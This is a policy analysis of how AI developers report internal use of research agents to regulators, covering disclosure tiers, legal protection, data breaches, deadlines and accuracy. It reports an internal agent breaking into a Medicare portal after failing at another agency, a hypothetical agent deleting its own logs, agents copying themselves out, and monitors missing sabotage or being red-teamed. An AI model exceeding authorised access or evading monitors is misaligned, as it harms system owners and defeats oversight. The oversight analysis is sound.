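Fist and colleagues think the commercial and geopolitical downsides of publishing are manageable. Most or all frontier companies in the United States and China probably understand the general technical measures already, such as how much extra computing power improves capability, so publishing them would change little. Companies also used to publish this kind of information. OpenAI published the architecture, training recipe and data behind its GPT-3 model in 2020, and Google published detailed findings on how capability grows with computing power and data in 2022. Fist and colleagues would still hold back breakthroughs that foreign companies haven't matched.

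Their argument is weaker for figures about one company, such as how it divides its computing power. Here they claim only that the public interest in the figures outweighs their commercial sensitivity, not that rivals already know them. That is a judgement about values, and a company with investors to repay will weigh the two differently.

Publicity might also improve companies' behaviour. Charnock and colleagues expect some developers to tighten their internal rules to look like the best in the industry, especially once a competitor has published stricter ones. But they note that a company could also point to a competitor's weaker rules as a reason not to improve its own.

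### The case for confidential filing

Companies will probably write more frankly if their readers can't quote them publicly. But Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests could deter some developers from testing rigorously. That would be worse than vague reporting, because a regulator can press a company to explain a vague answer but can't ask about a result that doesn't exist. Confidentiality only reduces this problem, because a developer may fear the regulator's reaction as much as bad press.

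Secrecy also keeps useful information from rivals and attackers. A sudden change in a company's computing use could reveal a large training run months before the model's release. A description of which agents nobody monitors would be even more useful to a foreign intelligence service.

Charnock and colleagues also worry that disclosure could set off a race. Suppose one company reveals that research agents now use 45% of its computing power, up from 20% three months earlier. Its rivals would probably conclude that agents had become productive. They might move computing power from their customers to their own agents before they could monitor those agents adequately.

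Secrecy can also feed a race. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and pressed for more American ones, until satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the United States was ahead. AI companies that can't see each other's figures may likewise overestimate their rivals' lead. There is little evidence so far. After OpenAI published its pretraining loss, Anthropic's visible response was to publish its own a month later, but both companies chose figures they were comfortable releasing.

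The race argument applies to the split of computing power, but it has little bearing on human review or incidents, because no company would speed up its research after learning that a rival had read only 12% of the code its agents wrote.

### Sorting items into tiers

Most proposals therefore use three tiers of readers: the public, outside auditors who sign confidentiality agreements, and the government. Charnock and colleagues suggest which tier should see information on each subject.

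One subject of disclosure is model lineage, meaning whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, for instance as a smaller or retrained version. Outsiders can use lineage to infer what safety training the internal model had and to trace a flaw from one model to its successors. Developers would disclose lineage to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay, so that competitors don't learn of a new model too early.

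Companies would publish the trend in their computing use, but not the amounts. If Merrow, the invented developer, reported its research agents' computing use as an index, with 100 for the first quarter and 180 for the third, readers would see rapid growth without learning how many chips it had. Where a summary like this is impossible, or might still provoke a race, companies would give the figures to auditors under confidentiality agreements or to regulators.

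Charnock and colleagues divide safety measures into alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, the monitors and filters that catch misbehaviour by a model or a user. Companies can usually publish their alignment practices without exposing a weakness. They should share the details of safeguards only with trusted readers, partly because a misaligned model could use them to avoid detection. This risk is specific to AI, because developers train models on text from the web, so a published description of a monitor may end up in the training data of the models it watches.

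Someone outside the company still needs those details, because outsiders find faults that staff miss. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers access to unpublished versions of their filters. The testers found ways past the filters, which the companies could then block.

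Under ARI's simpler rule, only the safety, evaluation and oversight category gets public summaries. ARI reasons that this information is less commercially sensitive than the rest and more useful to the public. The rule is easy to write into a statute, and it would show voters what share of agents' work people check. But each company's public summary would leave out even the growth in agents' computing use. The category also includes some of the most dangerous details, such as which kinds of sabotage a company's monitors miss. ARI asks only for summaries, so a sensible regulator could leave those details out, but the law should say so.

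Categories also overlap. Kolt and colleagues admit that a technique for aligning a model can be both a development secret and safety information worth sharing. So the regulator should assign a tier to each line of the form. Charnock and colleagues would let developers choose what to make public until the risks are clearer. This is the weakest part of their plan, because developers would keep the most awkward information private.

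A form that combined the two plans might sort its contents like this, with the government able to see everything:

| Item | Public | Auditors as well | Government only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model lineage | Families of models, after a short delay | Links between current internal models | Training runs not yet announced |
| Computing power by activity | Growth since a base quarter | Method and sample records | Actual amounts |
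| Human review | Share of changes that people read, by type of code | Review logs | Parts of the code with no working check |
| Safeguards | Kinds of safeguard, and whether outsiders tested them | Designs and test results | Serious weaknesses not yet fixed |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity | Transcripts and causes | Details that would help someone repeat the attack |

Auditors may well be the ones who find an unfixed weakness, so the last column covers who is allowed to read the combined file on all the developers.

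### Legal protection for filings

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. ARI relies on these exemptions to protect trade secrets and proprietary information in the filings it proposes. They would cover most of the figures but probably not all.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government gets from companies. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The company doesn't have to show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. The ruling strengthened protection for companies that must file by law, which had been weaker than protection for companies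 that file voluntarily, such as the nuclear operators.

The information must still be commercial. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington held that information doesn't become commercial just because releasing it would have commercial consequences. Merrow's split of computing power would easily count as commercial. An account of how one of its agents deleted its own logs would embarrass the company, but a judge might not consider it commercial. The agency would then need another reason to withhold it.

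Banks have much broader protection. Exemption 8 covers reports that a supervising agency prepares or uses about a financial institution's examination, operation or condition, and courts have interpreted it generously. AI developers aren't financial institutions, so the exemption would not cover similar reports about them, even if their regulator were modelled on the Federal Reserve.

Congress can fill the gap, because Exemption 3 covers records that another statute requires an agency to withhold. It did this for cyberattack reports in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Reports under that law are exempt from public records requests, nobody can use them as evidence in a lawsuit, and a company that files one keeps its legal privileges. Courts can still order the company to produce its underlying records. A law on automated research should do the same, so that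 a developer could describe an escape candidly and the victims could still sue and obtain the logs.

California exempts internal-use summaries and incident reports from its public-records law. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's quarterly summaries are also confidential, as Charnock and colleagues note.

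The freedom-of-information exemptions don't stop one federal agency from giving a filing to another. Federal employees can go to prison for revealing trade secrets without legal authority, and the penalties for leaking information shared between agencies also apply to the staff who receive it. But those penalties mainly deter leaks. They would not prevent Commerce from sending a filing to a Pentagon office that was in a dispute with the company. The Defense Production Act's secrecy clause is stricter.

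The Census Bureau's rules set a hard limit by barring other agencies from using a person's census answers for taxation, regulation or law enforcement. A ban that strict would defeat the purpose of filings on automated research, since officials may need to act on them. Congress could instead list the offices that may receive a filing and what they may use it for, and require every transfer to be recorded in a log that the developer can inspect later. Kolt and colleagues similarly suggest that developers might disclose dangerous capabilities to some agencies but not others.

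### The chemical-security portal

Legal protection does not secure confidential information against theft. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks, ran a programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists. Plants used an online portal to report their stocks of dangerous chemicals, weak points and security plans, along with personal details of people whom the government checked against a terrorist watchlist.

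In a letter to the companies concerned, CISA (2024) said that between 23 and 26 January 2024 an intruder got into a remote-access device connected to the portal. The intruder installed a program for running commands on the device and used it several times over two days. On 19 January, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect the same make of device.

CISA found no evidence that the intruder took any data or got beyond the device. It had encrypted everything in the portal and kept the keys where that kind of access couldn't reach them. It notified companies anyway, because it couldn't rule out that someone had seen the files. The breach probably didn't expose their contents, in large part because they were encrypted.

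The episode still exposed two problems with how the government handled the data. The portal held submissions going back to 2007, even though Congress had let the chemical programme expire in July 2023. CISA also took 146 days to send the letter, and it couldn't warn the people whose personal details it held because it had no authority to collect their addresses. It had to ask the chemical companies to warn them voluntarily.

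### The bank regulator's email

The breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) was much worse. An intruder used an account with administrative privileges to read staff emails and attachments from about May 2023 until February 2025. The OCC did not notice until Microsoft alerted it on 11 February 2025, the agency told bank chief executives (OCC, 2025).

Banking Dive reported that the intruder reached more than 100 mailboxes, including those of senior deputy comptrollers, and roughly 150,000 emails. The OCC confirmed that the emails included information banks had provided for supervision. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks*, they might also have described banks' cyber defences and vulnerabilities and contained National Security Letters, which are secret government demands for records in terrorism and espionage cases.

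The OCC was slow to tell the banks what had happened. In its first public notice, on 26 February, it reported no sign of any effect on the financial sector. On 8 April it told Congress that the intruder had seen highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Many banks learned of the breach only from the press that month (Sagalow, 2025). Banks must tell the OCC about their own serious computer incidents within 36 hours, but the OCC did not send the letter to chief executives until 14 April, 61 days after it had confirmed the intrusion.

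JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sending the OCC information electronically, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Bank of America reportedly did the same. Citi made no change because it hadn't been sending classified information by email. SIFMA (2025), a securities-industry group, and three other trade associations complained to the Treasury in June 2025 that some OCC examiners still expected banks to submit sensitive files through the usual channels while many firms were disconnected from the OCC's systems.

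The banks' reaction is a warning for AI reporting because the banks had a legal duty to answer and decades of practice. An AI developer that doubted a new regulator's security would have a defensible reason to stop filing, and officials would find it hard to tell whether the concern was sincere or an excuse.

Moving from email to a portal helps, but portals can have security flaws too. In April 2025 the OCC asked the security firm Mandiant to review BankNet, the OCC's portal for banks. In February 2026 an independent researcher found a vulnerability in BankNet and reported it under the OCC's vulnerability disclosure policy. The OCC fixed the flaw the next day and suspended nine systems as a precaution. After checking months of logs, it confirmed that nobody except the researcher had gained access.

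### Leaving the data with the company

The trade groups mainly propose that banks keep their most sensitive records and let examiners read them on the banks' own systems. SIFMA's *For Examiner Eyes Only* also recommends giving examiners samples, summaries and redacted versions instead of complete files. In July 2026 the bank regulators partly agreed. Under the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), a bank tells its examiners which documents it considers highly sensitive, such as network diagrams or the details of a security weakness. The examiners discuss this with the bank and decide whether they agree. They may then read the document on site or on the bank's system, or accept a redacted version, but they can still take a copy if they need one for the record.

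This division of labour would suit AI filings. The receiving body needs to know how many code changes nobody read, but it rarely needs the code itself. It could hold a short filing, while the developer kept the logs for a fixed number of years and opened them on request. The filing could include a digital fingerprint of each log, a short string of characters that would no longer match if anyone altered the log.

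Part of the banks' argument doesn't apply to automated research, where the material risk may be in details such as which training code has no human reviewer. The trade groups write that fine details often have little to do with an examiner's job of looking for material risks to the bank. When examiners read records on the company's own systems, the company can also see exactly what interests them. And a government that keeps no records of its own can't compare this year with last year if the company closes or stops cooperating. The government should therefore always hold the quarterly figures.

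The bank regulators also promised to tell banks about a serious breach within 72 hours. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced that the 72 hours would run from discovery, but under the joint statement they start only when the agency has also determined which banks the breach affected. In 2025 the OCC was still working that out two months after it discovered the intrusion. With only about half a dozen developers filing, an AI regulator could warn all of them as soon as it found an intruder.

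### What the office needs before the first filing

The AI regulator would have less to protect than the OCC, which supervises more than 1,000 banks. It could keep a few dozen filings a year on a handful of computers in a locked room with no internet connection. The added security would be worth the inconvenience to staff. Some intruders may be AI systems, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

Before it accepts anything, the office should have:

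- a way to receive filings that doesn't involve email, with the encryption keys stored separately from the files;
- a short list of people who may open each filing, and a log of who did. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's inspector general found in 2025 that the bureau lacked controls to limit staff access to confidential information about the firms it supervised;
- a test by skilled attackers from outside the office, who can delay the opening if they get in;
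- a backup method, such as reading on the company's premises, so that a breach doesn't stop the reports;
- a date for deleting old filings, including if the law behind them expires.

The office also needs a rule requiring it to run any AI model it uses on its own machines. An examiner who pasted Merrow's filing into a commercial chatbot for a summary would send it to one of Merrow's competitors, or send it back to Merrow along with the examiner's questions.

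### How over-classification would show

Officials have more reason to withhold information than to release it, because they may be prosecuted for releasing a damaging detail but rarely face consequences for withholding a harmless one. The federal panel that hears appeals over classified documents has released at least part of the text in most cases it has decided, which suggests that agencies withhold too much at first.

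Broad definitions make this worse. In August 2026 the OCC proposed a definition of confidential supervisory information that includes any internal agency memorandum, whether or not its release would hurt anyone, according to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026). The same proposal, and a similar one from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, would let people disclose some confidential material without asking the agency first. Morrison Foerster welcomed both because the existing rules had caused so much friction. An AI law would do better to define secrets by the harm their release would cause and require the company to explain that harm for each item.

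The office's records would show whether anyone was checking those explanations. Six developers filing seven fields every quarter could request secrecy at most 168 times a year. If the office granted every request, or companies gave the same reason each time, the office would be rubber-stamping them. It would be just as suspicious if one developer published a figure the office was withholding for another, or if a company put a "secret" number in a blog post or investor pitch.

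If filings were classified as national-security secrets, readers would need security clearances. Congressional staff, state officials and most outside auditors would lose access, and the office would have fewer analysts to choose from. A few items may justify classification, such as an unfixed weakness that would let someone steal a model. But classifying whole filings would also hide information that poses no danger to national security, such as human-review rates. An inspector general could check whether the office withholds too much by taking 20 withheld items at random each year, asking an independent engineer what harm releasing each could do, and publishing how many should have been public.

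## Setting reporting deadlines when research is speeding up

A filing is of little use to officials if the company has changed a great deal since writing it. Most proposals combine periodic filings, due on fixed dates, with event-triggered ones, due soon after something happens or is discovered, because a gradual change may never trigger a report and a sudden one needs to be reported before the end of the quarter.

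### How old a quarterly report is

Suppose Merrow, the invented developer, files every three months and takes a month to prepare each filing. On 30 April it sends a report describing its research as of 31 March, so the information is a month old when officials receive it. The next report arrives at the end of July, and by then the information officials have is four months old.

Call the reporting period T and the preparation time L. Then:

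- average staleness = L + T/2 = 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 months
- worst staleness = L + T = 1 + 3 = 4 months

If a capability doubles every d months, it has grown by a factor of 2^(staleness/d) since the date the report describes. METR's usual measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows by a factor of 2^(2.5/3.6) ≈ 1.6 over the average staleness of 2.5 months, and 2^(4/3.6) ≈ 2.2 over the maximum of 4 months. If the doubling time fell to one month, the factors would be 5.7 and 16.

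| Schedule | Staleness, average and worst | Growth if d = 3.6 months | Growth if d = 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, a month to prepare | 2.5 and 4 months | 1.6 and 2.2 | 5.7 and 16 |
| Quarterly, a week to prepare | 1.7 and 3.2 months | 1.4 and 1.9 | 3.3 and 9.4 |
| Monthly, a month to prepare | 1.5 and 2 months | 1.3 and 1.5 | 2.8 and 4 |
| Monthly, a week to prepare | 0.7 and 1.2 months | 1.2 and 1.3 | 1.7 and 2.3 |
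| Weekly, a day to prepare | 4.5 and 8 days | 1.03 and 1.05 | 1.1 and 1.2 |

On average, cutting a month of preparation helps twice as much as cutting a month from the reporting period. It may also be easier. A company can pull its computing use or its number of unread code changes from its records, while a written safety argument takes weeks of senior staff time. Merrow could send the numbers within a week and the argument within a month.

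The formula treats a report as a snapshot of the last day of the quarter. But many of the most useful figures are totals for the whole quarter, so on average they describe its midpoint and are a month and a half older than a snapshot would be. Their average staleness is four months and their maximum is five and a half, in which the time horizon would grow 2.9 times. The form should therefore ask for the final week's figures as well as the quarterly totals. L also includes any time officials take to read the filing.

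### Which doubling time to plan for

The doubling time has shrunk. METR (2026) put it at around seven months from 2019 to 2025. On that trend, a quarterly report is out of date by a factor of only 1.3 on average and 1.5 at worst. With a shorter doubling time, the quarterly summaries California adopted in September 2025 now leave officials further behind.

A time horizon 1.6 times longer doesn't make a model 1.6 times better at research. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Estimates of the doubling time are more robust than estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, changed how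 the estimate handles uncertain human completion times. These changes shifted the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas one kind of error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% error in the doubling time, d, would put the worst case for a quarterly report between 2.0 and 2.4, which hardly affects the choice of schedule.

AI progress may be slower on real research than on METR's tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer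 than Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. These findings are a good reason not to treat 3.6 months as the pace of research.

However, the filings would mainly cover how much companies use AI, which has grown faster than the time horizon. Claude's share of Anthropic's research work rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, doubling at least every 1.3 months on average. If it grew at a steady rate, the share in a filing describing 31 March would have been about 2%, and that filing would still have been the newest in late July, when the share was close to 20%. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on agents roughly quadrupled in at most three months.

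So the one-month column in the table is close to what happened to AI use this year, though a share can't keep doubling once it passes 50%. Nobody knows what the doubling time will be when a law takes effect, which is a reason not to fix the schedule in a statute. ARI would let the regulator set filing deadlines. The regulator could then shorten them quickly, but companies could also press it to lengthen them.

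### Deadlines in force and proposed

Existing clocks run from "as soon as" an incident comes to light to 15 days, and nearly all the periodic ones are quarterly.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Periodic filing | Event-triggered filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Risk summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | 15 days for a critical safety incident; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
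| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | As in California | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that sign it | No quarterly filing | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Securities rules | In force for public companies | Quarterly report | Four business days, once the company decides that a cyber incident is material to investors |
| White House instruction of October 2026 | No stated penalty | None | As soon as an incident comes to light |
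| BIS draft rule of 2024 | Never final | Quarterly notice, then answers within 30 days of questions | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Risk summary at least every three months, unless Commerce agrees otherwise | 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | None | Seven days after discovery |
| ARI | Proposal | Quarterly figures on automation | Four business days after discovering a material change |
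| Charnock and colleagues | Proposal | Every 90 days | On any significant change, if sooner |
| Delaney and colleagues | Proposal | Three months after the last report | 14 days after the safety argument stops holding |

California's law sets how often companies must report but doesn't limit how long they can take to prepare each report. A company could send a summary in June of an assessment it finished in March, and it could choose a reasonable schedule longer than a quarter. If it reported every six months and took a month to prepare each report, the information would be up to seven months old, and the time horizon would have grown by a factor of 3.8 in that time.

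Most of the event clocks cover incidents. Only the three proposals at the bottom of the table would regularly start a clock because a company had automated more of its work. The AI Incident Reporting Act would do so once, when a model first showed the ability. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer from September, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found that a company may have no clear duty to publicly disclose even alarming behaviour it discovers in testing, unless that behaviour causes something another law covers, such as a data breach or harm to consumers.

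The AI Incident Reporting Act would also require the Commerce Department to inform Congress within 48 hours in the most serious cases, PYMNTS reported. Drafters of other reporting rules should set a deadline for the government too, because officials can also lose a lot of time.

### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. OpenAI told the government in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of messages that a minister released to parliament.

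| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed that the flaw was real | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials had heard | 92 |

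Some accounts put the gap between the breach and the email at 84 days because they count from 18 June, the date in the United States. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's disclosure on 24 September.

If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August, a four-business-day one on 18 August, a seven-day one on 19 August and a 15-day one on 27 August. The strictest would have brought the notice forward by 26 days and the loosest by 14. Lawmakers argue about the difference between three days and 15, but it would have mattered far less here than the 54 days before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach. A deadline that runs from discovery doesn't shorten that delay. Anthropic took even longer, about four months, to notice that a test model was submitting visa applications.

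Such a clock can even reward a company for not looking. OpenAI found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after the Hugging Face break-in. A developer that never ran such a review would have had nothing to report and a cleaner record. Drafters can reduce this incentive in several ways:

- They can require companies to scan every agent's logs within a fixed time, say 30 days. With a 72-hour notice, officials would hear within 33 days of any incident that the scan caught.
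- Discovery can include an automated alert that nobody has opened after a week, so that ignoring alerts doesn't postpone the deadline.
- Each notice can give the date of the event as well as the date of discovery. If one company's gaps averaged 60 days and another's five, officials would know whose monitoring to examine.
- The law can treat a company leniently for old incidents that it finds in its own reviews. ARI would already protect a developer that corrects errors in its filings in good faith.

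According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it meant to give agencies a detailed account once it had finished investigating, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting for the full account is a common instinct. A two-stage rule addresses it by requiring an early notice and a fuller report later, as when nuclear operators phone first and follow up in writing. On 12 August OpenAI could have named the page, explained how its agent got in, and said it didn't yet know what the agent had taken. Services Australia could then have fixed the flaw a month earlier. It was still there in mid-September for anyone else to use.

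The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. A weekend followed, and Bot Mutiny reports, citing the Guardian, that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email. A reporting law needs to give companies a phone number that someone answers at night, and to require them to tell the owner of the affected system directly. Under every American rule in the table, OpenAI's formal notice would have gone to an American office, which would then have had to contact the Australian government.

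### Who decides that something has changed

Incidents at least have dates. The growth of automation usually doesn't, so the wording of a trigger matters more for automation than for break-ins.

ARI's trigger is a "material change" in the automation of AI research, a term borrowed from the 8-K, the prompt notice of major events that listed companies file. Lawyers know the word "material", but in securities law it refers to what matters to investors, and ARI's plan would need to define who takes the place of investors for AI. Under the securities rule for cyber incidents, a listed company's four business days begin when it determines that the incident is material, so deliberating longer delays the deadline, although the company isn't supposed to delay unreasonably. ARI's four days begin sooner, when the company discovers the change.

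The company still has to decide which changes count as material. If agents' share of Merrow's experiments rises by three percentage points a month, no single month looks like a material change, but after a year the share has risen by 36 points. Merrow's managers can miss this without being dishonest, because they see the numbers every week and get used to them.

Charnock and colleagues propose a report at each "significant change" in how a developer uses its internal models, or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. They argue that a fixed schedule is simpler to enforce and verify, while reports tied to changes could give officials more information but depend on companies to monitor themselves. They also warn that frequent triggers could lead to rushed or careless reports. They mostly leave the definition of "significant" to later work, but they say a company should report any new privileged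 use of a model, such as generating training data, even if it thinks its earlier safety argument still covers the risk. This rule is useful because a new use is much easier to date than a rising trend.

Under Delaney and colleagues' scheme, a company has 14 days to send an updated safety argument if the risk from a model's abilities, inclinations or access has risen since the last report, or if a serious unforeseen incident occurs. The company updates the whole argument if much of it has failed, and otherwise only the affected part. Fixing a bug or adding a single tool doesn't require an update, but the company still reports every quarter in case many small changes add up.

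The advantage of this approach is that officials have the argument in writing and can check whether it still holds. For example, if Merrow argued in March that its agents can't work unattended for more than a day, a test in May showing that they can work for three days would disprove the argument. But a vague argument is hard to disprove, so the rule could encourage companies to be vague. Each company should have to list in advance the findings that would invalidate its argument. The reporting trigger also depends on risk, so a company might double its use of agents without having to report it if its view of the risk hasn't changed.

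The two kinds of deadline would have worked differently for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic first used an early version internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. A quarterly report as of 31 March, with a month to prepare, would have reached officials on 30 April, more than three weeks after the announcement. Under the 14-day rule, officials would have had a safety argument by 10 March, four weeks before the announcement. A short notice could have gone out on 24 February, since it only needs to state that a more capable model is in use.

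A "whichever is sooner" deadline creates a loophole if an early report restarts the 90 days. Delaney and colleagues' quarterly report has the same loophole because it is due three months after the last one. A company could send a narrow update every 80 days and never have to send a full report. Periodic reports should be due on fixed calendar dates, regardless of what else the company has sent.

For a gradual change, a numerical trigger would work better than "material" or "significant" because the deadlines would shorten as research sped up, without a new law or a judgment about what was significant. Merrow might have to file whenever a listed figure, such as the number of research agents, had grown by half since its last filing. Growing by half takes about 0.58 times as long as doubling. If the figure doubled every seven months, it would reach the trigger in about four months, so the ordinary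 quarterly report would come first. If it doubled every 3.6 months, Merrow would have to file about every two months, and if it doubled every month, about every 18 days.

A ratio trigger works badly for shares that are already high. If AI writes 92% of Merrow's code changes, that share can never grow by half, but the share written by people can fall from 8% to 4% and then to 2%. For such figures, the trigger should track the share done by people. A company could also keep a figure just under the threshold by moving agents to another category. Officials might notice this if the figure grew by about 45% in several quarterly reports in a row. Another warning sign would be a listed figure that doubled between quarterly reports without an event-triggered filing.

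### Keeping urgent notices rare

Stricter reporting triggers produce more notices. If six developers each sent two notices a day because their lawyers preferred to report anything doubtful, the receiving body would get 4,380 a year. Reading them at half an hour each would take more than one full-time employee, and if three of them mattered, that would be one in every 1,460. Drug regulators had this problem with urgent safety reports, most of which contained nothing useful to them.

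If the reporting threshold is raised, officials will miss the small incidents that point to a pattern. Delaney and colleagues want a low threshold for odd behaviour in their periodic reports, to capture early warning signs as well as confirmed misalignment. That threshold is sensible for a quarterly table but would work very badly for 72-hour notices.

Urgent notices should be for events where a few days' delay would change what someone can do about them. Examples are an agent reaching another organisation's systems, the theft of model weights, an agent trying to copy itself out of the company, and a sudden loss of monitoring. A company would list all other events once a month, with one line each. The list would let officials see, for example, that a minor trick had gone from two cases to 40, and compiling it would take Merrow little time if its monitors already keep a log.

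Companies would also judge which events belong in the urgent group. They should record each event they considered for urgent reporting but decided against, with a one-sentence reason, and keep the record for examiners. Officials could check a few of these decisions each year. If victims or journalists regularly told officials about events that a company had put on the monthly list, that would show the system was failing.

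### Staff on site and live data

Reporting deadlines are needed because the people who need the information are outside the companies. A government could instead place its own staff inside them. Fist and colleagues want CAISI staff there to monitor major research projects, internal deployments and how each company handles risk. In ARI's plan, examiners would have to report immediately any imminent risk of severe harm that neither the federal standards nor the company's own framework addresses. This requirement would not depend on the company's judgement, as all the written deadlines do.

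A resident on site would have heard about Mythos Preview's internal use within days. Two residents at each of six developers would cost about $5.5 million a year, more than half of CAISI's present budget, assuming about $457,000 per resident, the Institute for Progress's implied cost per CAISI employee. But residents learn mostly what colleagues mention and what they have permission to open on the company's systems, and after a year they may start to find the company's habits normal. A useful check is whether their reports ever contain something the company hadn't already filed. If they don't, either the company is unusually open or the residents aren't seeing much.

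Outside researchers can do some of this reporting without a law. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's October research on 5 November, so its information was more current than a quarterly filing's would normally be. Earlier this year, METR also completed the first assessment of internal-deployment risk to cover several companies, with access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as Charnock and colleagues note. But these assessments require the companies' agreement, so there is no guarantee of another in the quarter when it matters most.

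Live data access is the other way to avoid reporting deadlines. The company would give officials a read-only feed of a few figures from its own systems, such as the number of agents running, the computing power used for each activity and the share of agents' work that is monitored. If the feed updated daily with a one-day delay, the information would be at most two days old. Companies already collect much of this data for their own use.

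A live feed would do little good without someone qualified to interpret it. Even after its long review of Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. If agents' computing use jumped by 60%, an official couldn't tell from the feed whether the cause was a breakthrough or a badly written job that kept restarting. A company could also relabel work to keep its reported use flat. A live connection to every developer would attract spies too, although a handful of counts would be less useful to them than the full filings.

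At today's pace, with figures doubling every 3.6 months, replacing a monthly table prepared in a week with a daily feed would cut the average error from about 15% to about 1%, and few decisions would depend on that difference. If figures doubled every month, the monthly table would be off by about 66% on average and 130% at worst. It makes sense to have companies build the feed and test it once a year, and to let the regulator switch it on for a company whose listed figures start doubling in less than two months. At that speed, the current figures can be four times those in a quarterly report.

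Fist and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which jumps as large as Mythos come every week or every day. Officials with a live feed might see a jump on the day it happened and still need weeks to agree on a response. By the time they met, the model under discussion would be several versions old, so they would have to settle in advance who may act on the data and what actions they may take.

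## Making sure reports are accurate

Officials who decide in advance how to respond to a filing rely on its figures being accurate. But a company writes the filing from its own records, and usually nobody outside the company can check the filing against those records.

Suppose Merrow, the invented developer, reports that people read 12% of its AI-written code changes. Merrow has made an honest error if the true figure is 9% and a script counted some reviews twice. It is framing its results selectively if the 12% is right but it mentions a jump in serious defects only in an annex. It is reporting a falsehood if its managers know the true figure is 4%.

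Lies and honest mistakes in reports need different treatment. The threat of prison may stop a manager from lying, but it won't fix a faulty script, and it could frighten the engineer who finds the fault into saying nothing.

| Tool | Honest error | Selective framing | Falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed definitions and kept records | Prevent many and help to trace the rest | Stop a company from choosing its own measures | Leave evidence |
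| An officer who certifies the filing | Makes managers test how they produce the figures | Covers misleading omissions, which are hard to prove | Gives prosecutors someone to charge |
| Fines and prison | Can discourage corrections | Little effect when each statement is true | Work if detection is likely |
| Protection for good-faith correction | Brings errors out | Little effect | None, by design |
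| Whistleblower channels | Little effect | Staff know what the filing left out | Often bring it to light |
| Outside checks | Find large errors | Reveal omissions if the checkers can look beyond the form | Find it, given access to records |

### Definitions and records

Fixed definitions stop a company from choosing the measure that makes it look best, and they make errors easier to find, but only for figures that an examiner can recompute from a log that still exists.

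ARI would require developers to keep internal records and would penalise those that don't. The penalty should be at least as heavy as the one for a false statement. Otherwise, a company with something to hide could face a lighter penalty by destroying its records than by lying. Congress faced this problem after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set a maximum of 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation.

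The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to keep, for at least five years, audit reports and any passages they redact from published documents. It has no such rule for the data behind the quarterly risk summaries, so a company might legally delete logs that an official later needs to check an old summary.

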